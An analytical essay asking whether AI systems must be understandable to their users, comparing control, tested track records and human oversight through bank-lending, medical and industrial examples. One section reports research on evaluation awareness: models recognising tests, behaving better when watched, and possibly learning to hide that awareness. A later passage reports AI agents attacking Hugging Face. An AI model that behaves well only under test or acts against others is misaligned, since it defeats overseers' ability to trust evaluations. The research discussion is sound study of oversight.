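4. Therefore, some failures will go uncorrected unless users and affected people can understand the system.

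Suppose the bank's letter tells an applicant that she still owes money on a car she paid off last year. She would spot the mistake, which a bank employee looking at the same file would miss. But the third premise is too strong. The nurse in Kieseberg and colleagues' example can reject a diagnosis of testicular cancer in a woman without understanding any of the reasons for it. A safer premise is that people recognise more failures when they understand the reasons, but it supports only a weaker conclusion.

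A Dutch steel mill offers some evidence from practice. Estel Hoogovens opened the highly automated mill at IJmuiden in 1975, and its output was lower than that of plants using traditional methods. The operators did not fully understand how the computer controlled the line. According to van Emden and Vellino, they were tempted to intervene when the computer was running accurately, and after learning to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have. They trusted the computer too little at first and too much later. Consultants recommended displays to help operators understand the computer's decisions. They also wanted the operators in closer touch with the process, because the new design enclosed the steel and hid it from view. The mill's troubles therefore can't be blamed entirely on a lack of understanding.

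Opacity can also make it harder to learn from an error after someone notices it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, contrasts language models with aircraft, whose flight recorders help investigators reconstruct a crash. After a failure, investigators may find that a model's output contributed to it without finding which instructions or internal states produced that output. Logs like those Nadella wants would preserve the instructions but would not explain the internal states. This difficulty is a reason for experts to understand the model, but it does not show that the applicant must.

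The argument from aims doesn't require anything to have gone wrong from the controller's point of view:

1. Whoever controls a system can choose what it aims at.
2. A system can pursue that aim without error and still act against its users' interests or wishes.
3. Users can object to the aim only if they can find out what it is.
4. Therefore, users need to understand the system's aim even when the controller sees nothing to correct.

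A bank's model might predict how much profit the bank will make from a loan applicant, while she assumes that it predicts whether she will repay. It could give her a low score because she tends to repay early and so pays little interest. Better monitoring would not help her, because the bank has full control and the model is doing what the bank wants. Zhu and colleagues make the more general point that passing every technical check doesn't settle whether people should reconsider a goal or accept a trade-off.

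This argument requires users to understand a system's aim, but not its detailed workings. One sentence in the letter could tell the applicant that the model predicts profit, and she wouldn't need to follow its hundreds of inputs. But such an explanation can mislead when a system's behaviour departs from its stated aim. If the bank wants the model to predict repayment but it in effect sorts people by postcode, the bank would mislead the applicant without meaning to, and someone would have to examine the model or its results to find out.

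The argument from learning concerns what people gain from a system that is already right:

1. AI systems can reach correct results that no person has reached.
2. A correct result does not by itself give anyone an understanding of why it is correct.
3. That understanding is valuable, either for its own sake or for what people can do with it.
4. Therefore, a system that supplies only results leaves out something valuable, however reliable and well controlled it is.

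Berliner and Day's games illustrate the second premise, since they learned so little from the table's correct play that they kept failing. Michie and Johnston cared about this because they believed computers would eventually produce new knowledge that could help end poverty and disease, provided people could understand how the machines worked. In a current example from Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and the Association for Human Mathematics responded by calling for a science "that centers human understanding".

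But learning from a system does not always require understanding it. Zhu and colleagues cite the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that people can come to understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of the model's computation. A mathematician who gets a proof from a neural network mainly wants to understand the proof and may not care how the network found it. She would also be satisfied with an opaque program that wrote excellent textbooks.

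It is also unclear whether learning is a safety goal. If a reliable checker has verified a proof, people are in little danger from being unable to follow it. But learning can affect safety through people's skills. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people performed worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another in which a structured AI tutor improved learning. People who have lost a skill can't take over when someone switches the system off. In that case, learning matters because it preserves control.

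The argument from aims therefore seems to be the strongest argument for treating understanding as a goal separate from control. An advocate of control can accept the argument from errors and treat users as extra monitors, and can accept the argument from learning without calling it a matter of safety. Neither response addresses a harmful aim that the controller chose.

### Controls in the hands of users

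A different argument concerns users who do have some control. In their short position paper *You should not control what you do not understand*, Barbosa and Barbosa claim, "Control without understanding is dangerous." They worry that companies will respond to users' distrust by giving them more influence over AI models. Users like having this influence, even when they don't intend to use it. But people who operate systems they don't understand make more mistakes, and those mistakes matter more in more important tasks.

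People often learn software by trying things out, which is safe if they can undo the results. Barbosa and Barbosa argue that this works badly with AI, because a model's behaviour may be too complex to predict from a few trials. Users also usually don't know what data the model learned from, so they can't tell which new cases it will handle poorly. Suppose the bank gives its clerk a slider that increases the weight of income. She tries it on a few familiar applicants and likes the results. She does not know that the training data included few self-employed people and that the model now misjudges many of them.

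Barbosa and Barbosa conclude that developers should help users understand a model before giving them control over it. The explanation should suit the particular user without being too simple to account for what the model does. They also hold that controlling the model itself demands more understanding than controlling its outcomes. Moving the slider could harm hundreds of applicants, while overruling one score could harm one.

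The paper reports no experiment of its own, and most of what it calls control is closer to Critch and Krueger's "instruction". A clerk needs to know much less about a model to stop using it than to adjust it. The paper also argues only that people need to understand a system to use its controls safely, which is a weaker claim than that understanding is a separate goal. The argument doesn't help the applicant, who has no controls to misuse. A bank could even follow the paper's advice by taking the slider away from the clerk without explaining anything to her.

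### Interpretability as a design requirement

Michie and Johnston hoped to build programs from human concepts. Today's neural networks learn their own internal representations, so researchers who share that hope have to look for structure inside the network or design the network to make its structure easier to find. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that designers should build networks whose structure is easier to find and treat internal transparency as a basic requirement. They want models with separable modules, components that each stand for only a few things, and permanent records that link an output to the internal steps that produced it.

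Like Michie and Johnston, Sengupta and colleagues distrust explanations added afterwards. Someone can manipulate SHAP, a popular tool for estimating how much each input contributed to an output, so that its estimates point to harmless inputs when the model relies on sensitive ones. They prefer methods that test causes directly. In activation patching, for example, researchers run a model on a normal input, then on a corrupted one that makes it fail, and copy the activity of one internal component from the normal run into the corrupted run. If the right answer returns, they have evidence that the component helps to produce it. Sengupta and colleagues hope that such methods could let a regulator confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms.

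They accept that these design constraints trade off against a model's raw capacity, but suggest that some designs may avoid the loss. They also acknowledge that one component often responds to several unrelated things, that the methods take a great deal of expert work and do not yet scale to the most advanced models, and that more than one interpretation may fit the same behaviour. They warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling account of a model gives auditors false confidence but fails under scrutiny. Their paper is a proposal and does not test whether a model built this way would be safer.

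The explanations proposed in *Interpretability as Alignment* are meant for auditors, regulators, insurers and certification bodies. The applicant would understand the bank's model no better, but she might have a better reason to trust it, because someone independent had examined how it works. Her trust would still be extrinsic, in Jacovi and colleagues' terms. The paper thus supports understanding as a safety goal, but not the claim that *users* must be the ones who understand.

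Zhu and colleagues come closer to that claim, but they define understanding relative to a person and a purpose, which makes the requirement easier to meet. A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things. By this standard, the applicant might need to know what the model predicts, what counted most against her, and what would have changed the result, but she doesn't need to trace circuits in a network. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their approach with two hypothetical cases, so they have not shown that engineers can provide this information in practice.

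### Understanding without the power to act

Being understandable does not make a system beneficial, although some advocates may be tempted by the stronger claim that it does. An applicant could understand the decision tree with the postcode rule perfectly and it would still refuse her. Nor does understanding a bad offer always allow someone to turn it down. Suppose a lender publishes a one-line rule that it charges double interest to anyone whom another bank has refused. A borrower reads the rule, sees exactly how it exploits her, and still signs because she needs her car repaired to keep her job.

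Zhu and colleagues write that accountability requires evidence, the authority to decide and an opportunity to respond, as well as understanding. They also refer to the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for what can happen when an organisation makes people responsible for a system without giving them enough control over it. The bank's clerk could end up in this position if the bank shows her the reasons for every score but does not let her change any score. The explanations might then leave her worse off, because the bank could later say that she saw the problem and passed the score on.

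The benefit of understanding a system depends on the user's power to act, and vice versa. Let u be the chance that a user understands a harmful decision well enough to see the harm, and let a be the chance that she can then avoid it or get it corrected. If she can do so only after seeing the harm, her chance of escaping it is u × a. Suppose that better explanations raise u from 0.2 to 0.8. If a is 0.05, her chance rises from 1 to 4 per cent. If a is 0.5, it rises from 10 to 40 per cent, a gain ten times as large from the same explanations. Greater power to act would not help a user who never sees the harm.

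Michie and Johnston's demand for refutable decisions may already assume that users have such power. In their examples, the supervisors can override the system and the officer can decline to launch. The applicant's refutation helps only if someone at the bank has to act on it. The defensible claim is therefore that understanding tends to make a system more beneficial to users who can refuse it or have it corrected. To refuse, they need a tolerable alternative, which the borrower with the broken car doesn't have. Even when users can refuse a system or have it corrected, the benefit isn't guaranteed, since they can misjudge their own interests or use what they know to game the system at other people's expense.

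The best reply is that people's power to act can change, and understanding can help those without power gain some. A single applicant can't make the bank abandon a rule about postcodes. But if a thousand refused applicants know about the rule, they can compare their letters and take them to a regulator, a newspaper or a court. They could hardly begin if each knew only that her score was low. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that understanding consequences and other people's reasons supports collective self-government. In the calculation, a can rise when u rises for many people at once, so explanations may be worth giving even to people who can't act on them individually.

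This reply is strong when a rule harms many people and the law or public opinion is likely to condemn it. It is weaker when the rule is legal and few people care, or when the person harmed needs help quickly. The borrower needs her car on Monday, but a campaign against the lender might not succeed until next year. A right to have someone with authority reconsider her case this week would probably help her more than a better explanation, although she would still need to know about the rule to ask for an exception.

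## The view that a tested record can replace understanding

Some writers think that people can reasonably rely on an opaque AI system as long as someone has tested it well enough on the task it will perform. A driver probably doesn't understand her car's brakes, but she trusts them because the manufacturer tested the design and cars like hers have stopped reliably for years. People rely on medicines, lifts and aircraft in much the same way.

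This view differs from the control view because a good record gives people reason to rely on a system even when nobody can intervene in time. An airbag inflates before the driver can react, so her trust in it rests on earlier crash tests. Similarly, if the bank's model approves loans and pays them out within seconds, no clerk can stop a bad payment. The bank might still have good reason to rely on the model if it knows how often such payments go wrong.

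### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In both cases, evidence that patients got better justified the treatment.

Explanations have sometimes been worse guides than trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The investigators stopped the trial early because these people were developing more lung cancer, and dying at a higher rate, than those who took neither. A patient who heard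 the reasoning behind either treatment would have felt that she understood it, but the treatment could still have harmed her.

Doctors can therefore have a plausible explanation for a harmful treatment and none for a good one. Defenders of tested records conclude that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, a hospital choosing a diagnostic AI system should compare its accuracy with that of the alternatives. If the hospital insists on a simpler but less accurate model, some patients will go undiagnosed. Like the drivers in Kieseberg and colleagues' comparison, doctors often can't explain their own judgements either, and a program's accuracy is easier to measure than a doctor's.

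The argument is weaker in fields where people understand the causes well. Structural engineers can calculate what a bridge will bear and explain each choice, so they would lose a reliable guide if they gave up explanations. Lending seems closer to medicine, since nobody has a complete theory of why people fail to repay.

Accuracy also matters to patients only as a means to better health. A doctor has to interpret the system's output and decide what to do, so her patients might be healthier if she used a less accurate system that she could interpret. Defenders of tested records can accept this and say that the trial should measure the health of patients whose doctors use the system, rather than the accuracy of the system alone. If patients do better with the interpretable system, the hospital should buy it. But understanding would then matter only if it improved results, and Michie and Johnston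 wanted it to matter more than that.

A trial of this kind requires much more than the usual accuracy figure on held-back cases. Drug regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, and a hospital would likewise approve an AI system for a particular task. Testers would try it on data from several different settings and look for situations where it fails. They would compare it with ordinary care before anyone relied on it and keep checking it afterwards.

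### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have worked out in more detail what this kind of trust requires, mostly by studying computer simulations of epidemics and the climate. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) begins with Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person if she does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if, given human limits, she could not know them all. A large simulation is essentially opaque to everyone, because even someone with a record of every step would not live long enough to check them. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results.

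Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a theory of what justifies a belief. According to Goldman, a person's belief in a claim is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. In his example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck does not. In their version, computational reliabilism, the process is a reliable computer simulation and the claim is about its results.

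Goldman's version doesn't require anybody to show that m is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that requirement. A scientist can justifiably believe a result without surveying the computation, but if she says that a particular test shows the simulation to be reliable, she must be able to give reasons for trusting the test. They name four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
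- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. In one example, two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely about when it would peak, although one followed individual people and the other followed populations linked by travel. They differed by 5 to 10 per cent on how many people would catch it.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques for building simulations carry their own record from earlier projects.
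- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result is plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but climate scientists have to lean on it where data are scarce.

They do not say how to measure the strength of each source, or how much reliability is enough. They also admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends, since each test needs a reason to trust it, and that reason needs another.

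Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI. Two of the four sources, verification and robustness, seem weaker there. Scientists write down the equations a simulation should solve, so they can verify it against them. The bank's model learned its formula from past loans, and nobody has an independent statement of what that formula should be. Robustness is also harder to show, since five models that learned from the same loans may agree only because they share the same gaps. Evidence of reliability therefore has to come mostly from validation and past performance, which makes the choice of test cases very important.

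### Other ways to meet the same aims

People who demand explanations usually want them for some further purpose. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* that people can often achieve that purpose by other means, according to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the same name.

A regulator who suspects the bank's model of marking people down for where they live can test it without understanding its internal numbers. She can submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode, and compare the scores. Doing this with a thousand applications would give her good evidence about the effect of postcodes, whether or not the bank's explanations are faithful. But she would still have to think of testing postcodes, and the model might work out where people live from something else in the file.

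Understanding is harder to replace when someone wants to dispute a single decision. Suppose the model is right about 95 applicants in 100. This record gives the bank a reason to use the model, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether she is among the other five. The bank could offer to have a loan officer review her file, which would not require explaining the score. But the officer might make the same mistake about the car she has paid off, and she would not know to correct him.

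A good record may also be irrelevant to whether a decision is fair. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, by Smart, James and colleagues, distinguishes the justification for believing a model's output from the moral justification for acting on it. Even with excellent evidence that applicants from one postcode default more often, the bank might treat a careful borrower unfairly by refusing her because of her neighbours, and further accuracy tests would not settle whether it had.

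### Trusting the testers

The clerk and the applicant can't run a trial of the bank's model. To trust it because of its record, they have to trust whoever chose the test cases, ran the tests and reported the results. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust.

Patients are in the same position with medicines, but a regulator examines the trials for them. A bank that tests its own model and publishes one accuracy figure offers much less assurance. The applicant would want to know whether the test included people like her, whether anyone outside the bank repeated it, and whether the bank would have published a bad result. She may never ask these questions herself, but she benefits if a regulator or a journalist can ask them.

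Philosophers disagree about whether trust in people can extend to opaque systems. Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientific knowledge depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their work, and that nobody can take appropriate responsibility for the workings of an opaque AI system. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs such trust but thinks people can take that responsibility. He argues that Koskinen overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are.

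For users, it may matter more that someone is accountable for the testing. The bank's managers can explain why they released the model after testing it on five hundred applications rather than fifty thousand, even though they cannot justify every number inside it.

### Cases the tests did not cover

A test record supports trust only in conditions like those of the tests. Even in those conditions, ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see none can be 95 per cent confident that p is below roughly 3/n. Three thousand tests without a failure would therefore show that the system probably fails less than once in a thousand cases, but showing that it probably fails less than once in a million would take about three million. The calculation does not apply if users' cases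 differ from the ones the testers chose.

Sometimes using a system changes the conditions it was tested under. In one case, a neural network learned to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it was more accurate than the alternatives. It ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care, it might have sent these patients home, and the network's good record would no longer have applied. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

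Defenders of tested records respond that the network had a good record at predicting deaths under existing care but had never been tested as a way of allocating care, so a hospital that used it only as tested would have been safe. They add that understanding a model can also mislead people, since someone who sees which factors it relies on may mistake them for causes.

This reply is right about what the record covered, but the hospital still has to notice that its new use differs from the old one. Someone who could see that the model treated asthma as a good sign would have been warned before any patient came to harm, whereas continued monitoring would have revealed the problem only after patients had died. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* gives generalisation as one of two reasons why opacity matters in medicine. The other is opacity's effect on how well doctors and machines decide together.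 The objection has little force where conditions are stable and failures do little harm and are quickly visible. It has even less where a checker can examine each result separately, as with machine-checked mathematics.

### Systems that can recognise a test

A lithium tablet works the same way in a clinical trial as it does at home, but an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even a spotless test record could be poor evidence of how it will behave with users.

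In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a measurement of evaluation awareness. They had studied an experimental training run from the development of OpenAI's o3 model. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent early in the run to 20.6 per cent late in it. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who returned to the run in March 2026 on OpenAI's alignment blog, explain that these figures measure how often the model's chain of thought mentioned that its alignment was being tested. On capability tests, the figure stayed at zero. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no alignment tests, so the model had not been trained on the tests it learned to recognise.

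The model's awareness of being tested had a partial effect on its behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that the model acted covertly more often when researchers deleted remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that such remarks have little effect on what reasoning models do, so the evidence it presents is mixed.

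As a simplified case, suppose that a model misbehaves at rate r in real use, recognises a fraction d of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then measure a rate of r × (1 − d), so the true rate is the measured rate divided by 1 − d. If d is 0.206, the true rate is about 1.26 times the measured rate, which a cautious tester could allow for. If d is 0.95, it is twenty times as high. Real models are less consistent than this, but the measured rate could still be far too low if the 20.6 per cent leaves out many of the tests that the model recognised.

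A tested record probably can't replace understanding. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal activity they could examine. In all six, they found internal signals that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test questions gave no sign of test awareness, and the internal signals did little to predict which responses would do so. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model said so often that it was being tested.

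Later measurements suggest that newer models are better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. These figures aren't comparable with the 20.6 per cent, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise tests when asked may seldom think about them unprompted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments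 on whether they exploit loopholes, though it treats this as a lower bound.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists ways for testers to respond, including making tests look more like real use, keeping descriptions of tests out of the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Testers can also rely more on records from real use, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI found reasoning about grading or monitoring in only about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT responses it sampled. But a record of real use takes time to build, and any failures in it will already have affected real users. A model might also behave well only while it believes someone is watching.

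Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested might only teach it to stop mentioning that awareness. On one test, which tempts a model to falsify records, the model from late in the training run misbehaved 95.2 per cent of the time and reasoned about grading or monitoring 54.9 per cent of the time. In the released o3, after further training, the figures were 0.7 and 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to keep quiet about the test.

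Test results would look the same under either of these possibilities. One promising way to distinguish them is to intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals and some knowledge of what its internal signals mean. For systems that can recognise a test, a trustworthy record may therefore depend on experts understanding part of the system, although the users who rely on that record would not have to.

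## Whether people can control what they do not understand

A good test record gives people a reason to rely on a system, but someone still has to intervene when conditions change or the record proves misleading. Advocates of control think people can intervene without knowing how the system works. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), gave a reason to doubt this.

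### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build. He worried about how long it would take them. Some checkers programs of the time learned from past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the people who had programmed them. A programmer could study such a program's strategy later, but by then the game was over. In more serious matters, Wiener warned, criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". His argument runs roughly as follows:

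1. To prevent a harm, a person needs a way to stop the machine and information that tells her when to use it.
2. Automation leaves operators without a working understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions or what its moves are for.
3. A fast machine may finish its task before they can regain that understanding.
4. Therefore, a person can have a working off switch and still be unable to prevent the harm.

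Wiener compares her to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense what position his body is in. Her control is only nominal in the same way.

The argument leaves open what kind of information the person needs. In another of Wiener's examples, a man programs his bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He could have stopped it on any day, and a weekly count of unsold bottles would have saved him even if he knew nothing about the machinery. Similarly, a driver heading for a wall needs to see it sooner, and knowing how the engine works won't help her.

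Wiener's better point concerns harms that the machine's measure of success leaves out. He imagines a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. Someone watching only the score would think all was well until the end. To foresee the harm, they would have to know where the machine's moves were leading. They might learn this by following its reasoning, or by testing its plans in a simulation that counted deaths.

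Some writers go further than Wiener and make understanding part of the definition of control. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) discuss "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. They hold that people can intervene effectively only when they understand how an AI system makes decisions. This is too strong as a general claim, since Critch and Krueger's Alice can fire Bob without knowing what has gone wrong with him, and she may be right to do so. But Liu and Xu also draw on a more modest account, in which people must be able to make informed choices in time to influence the system. On that account, Alice has to notice that Bob is behaving erratically before he does much damage.

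To contain the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI needed to know whose they were but not why they had acted. The attack took place on 11–13 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Until it had traced the attack to them, it could hardly use whatever means it had of stopping them. OpenAI began to contain the agents more than five weeks before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account of their apparent motive on 26 August.

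### Three Mile Island and IJmuiden

People had trouble controlling automated systems long before machine learning. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a small valve stuck at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cut off part of the cooling water. According to Michie and Johnston, between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes. A government reactor inspector later told a congressional committee that he was "thoroughly not able to follow what was going on".

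The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that equipment failures started the accident, but the operators' actions made it serious. It would have stayed minor if they had kept the emergency cooling on during the early stages. The escaped radiation had a negligible effect on people's physical health, but the accident badly damaged the reactor and cost an estimated one to two billion dollars. The commission attributed the operators' mistakes largely to confusion.

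The operators therefore had the power to intervene, and they made matters worse by using it. They also had plenty of data. The control panel displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but it had no direct indication that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. The operators could not see some important indicators, and they had no way to suppress unimportant alarms on the panel. Regulators had not expected the operators to be a source of danger. One senior official described a "mindset" in which the operator was "a force for good", so that ignoring his contribution only made a safety estimate more cautious.

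An advocate of control could reply that the operators needed better instructions more than understanding. The commission found some support for this. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system had warned that operators at another plant had mistakenly turned off their emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent no new ones. A one-line rule might have prevented the accident, and an operator could have followed it without knowing the reason.

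However, people can write rules only for problems they foresee. Engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe in great detail, and had automated the response because such a break leaves people no time to act. They had paid much less attention to combinations of small failures that develop slowly. The commission thought these required operators and supervisors who understood the plant thoroughly, since no manual covers every combination. So the case for understanding is strongest when a failure is unfamiliar and leaves people enough time to think.

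At the IJmuiden steel mill, described earlier, confused operators intervened too late. According to a *New Scientist* account that Michie and Johnston quote, the operators also became so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control stations unmanned.

Confusion can evidently make operators do too much or too little, so training them to be generally bolder or more cautious would not have solved both problems. But in both cases, the operators understood neither the industrial process nor its automation. A clerk who knows a lot about lending but little about the bank's model may do better.

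### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automation tends to make people worse at supervising it. Her paper draws on earlier research, mostly on process industries such as chemicals and power. Designers automate whatever they can, which typically leaves an operator to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Watching is harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Asking the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic system may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control. (This is a practical difficulty for Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition,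 which requires people to ask for a shutdown whenever they should.)

Even a fully alert operator can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because it makes decisions faster than he can and takes more factors into account. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, his judgement of those decisions is unreliable too, which is why Bainbridge calls monitoring the computer "an impossible task".

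An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automated system must act on very little information. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but he has no such preparation. He is also out of practice, and something has probably gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on skills their operators had learned in manual work, and that the next generation of operators would not have them. The bank could face the same problem once its experienced loan officers retire.

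If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge concludes, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a speed, that he can follow, even when this is less efficient. Michie and Johnston reached nearly the same conclusion a year later. But she does not think that every system needs a person who understands it in this way. Her advice depends on how quickly a failure develops and how much it costs to stop:

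| Situation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | The system shuts itself down automatically. |
| The process can safely run on for several minutes | An operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | Operators rely on responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. |
| The failure is over within seconds | A reliable automatic response deals with it. If nobody can build one and a failure would cost too much, nobody should build the process either. |

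Only the second row gives the operator time to work out what has gone wrong. The first row is close to what Kieseberg and colleagues want, and it fits the bank's model fairly well, provided the bank has kept some loan officers. It fits an aircraft in flight badly, because the crew can't simply stop. They have to stabilise the aircraft, which requires knowing a good deal about its condition.

### Studies of human overseers

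Bainbridge wrote about people who supervised physical processes, but many of today's overseers decide whether to accept a recommendation about a person. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight and compared their assumptions with the research. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for oversight that is "meaningful". He found that the great majority of studies suggest people can't reliably do what these policies expect.

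Some overseers accept too many of an algorithm's outputs, and others reject the wrong ones. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but they tend to do so by detaining people the algorithm recommended releasing. Many judges are also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Oversight worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

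Green doubts that a better understanding of the algorithms would have helped these overseers. Policies that call for meaningful oversight usually require overseers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to avoid depending on it too much. He argues that each of these is either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve. For example, a judge who is biased against a defendant may stay biased after someone explains the risk score to her. Green's findings are therefore evidence against relying on a human veto, but they do not show that a veto would work better if overseers understood the algorithm.

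Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied the same problem for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They also conducted interviews and workshops. The participants in the experiment made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a generic one that discriminated. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

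In an earlier account of the project, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that these participants largely ignored the AI's advice. People who ignore advice can still discriminate on their own. The experiment varied the fairness of the advice, not how well participants understood the AI, so it doesn't show whether better-informed overseers would have caught the discrimination. It does show that giving experienced professionals the final say is not enough to prevent discrimination.

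In a newer laboratory experiment at the University of Washington, people chose job candidates with help from an AI that made some racially biased recommendations. According to HCAMag's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?*, the participants "mirrored the AI". This seems to conflict with the European result, although the tasks and participants differed. A second article, HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, reports that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious biases. The test did not explain how the AI worked. At least part of the problem lay in how people judged the candidates, and explaining the model might not have fixed that part.

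### When a veto is worth having

An overseer can be useful even if she is sometimes wrong. Whether her veto does more good than harm depends on how often the system is wrong, how well she picks out its errors, and how serious each kind of mistake is. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose the bank's model makes decisions and a clerk can stop any of them. Let w be the share of decisions that are wrong. Let h be the share of wrong decisions she stops, and f the share of right decisions she stops by mistake. Stopping a wrong decision avoids a loss L, and stopping a right one costs C. On average, her veto gains w × h × L per decision and costs (1 − w) × f × C. It is worth having only if

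w × h × L > (1 − w) × f × C.

Dividing both sides by w × f × L gives

h / f > ((1 − w) / w) × (C / L).

If one decision in ten is wrong and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the right-hand side is 9, so the clerk must be more than nine times as likely to stop a wrong decision as a right one.

In a thousand decisions, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. A clerk who stops 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones causes the bank 30 more losses than she prevents, though her record sounds competent. If she could halve her needless stops to 45, she would prevent 15 more losses than she caused. A clerk who can't tell wrong decisions from right ones stops the same share of each. If she stops a random fifth of all decisions, she prevents 20 losses and causes 180.

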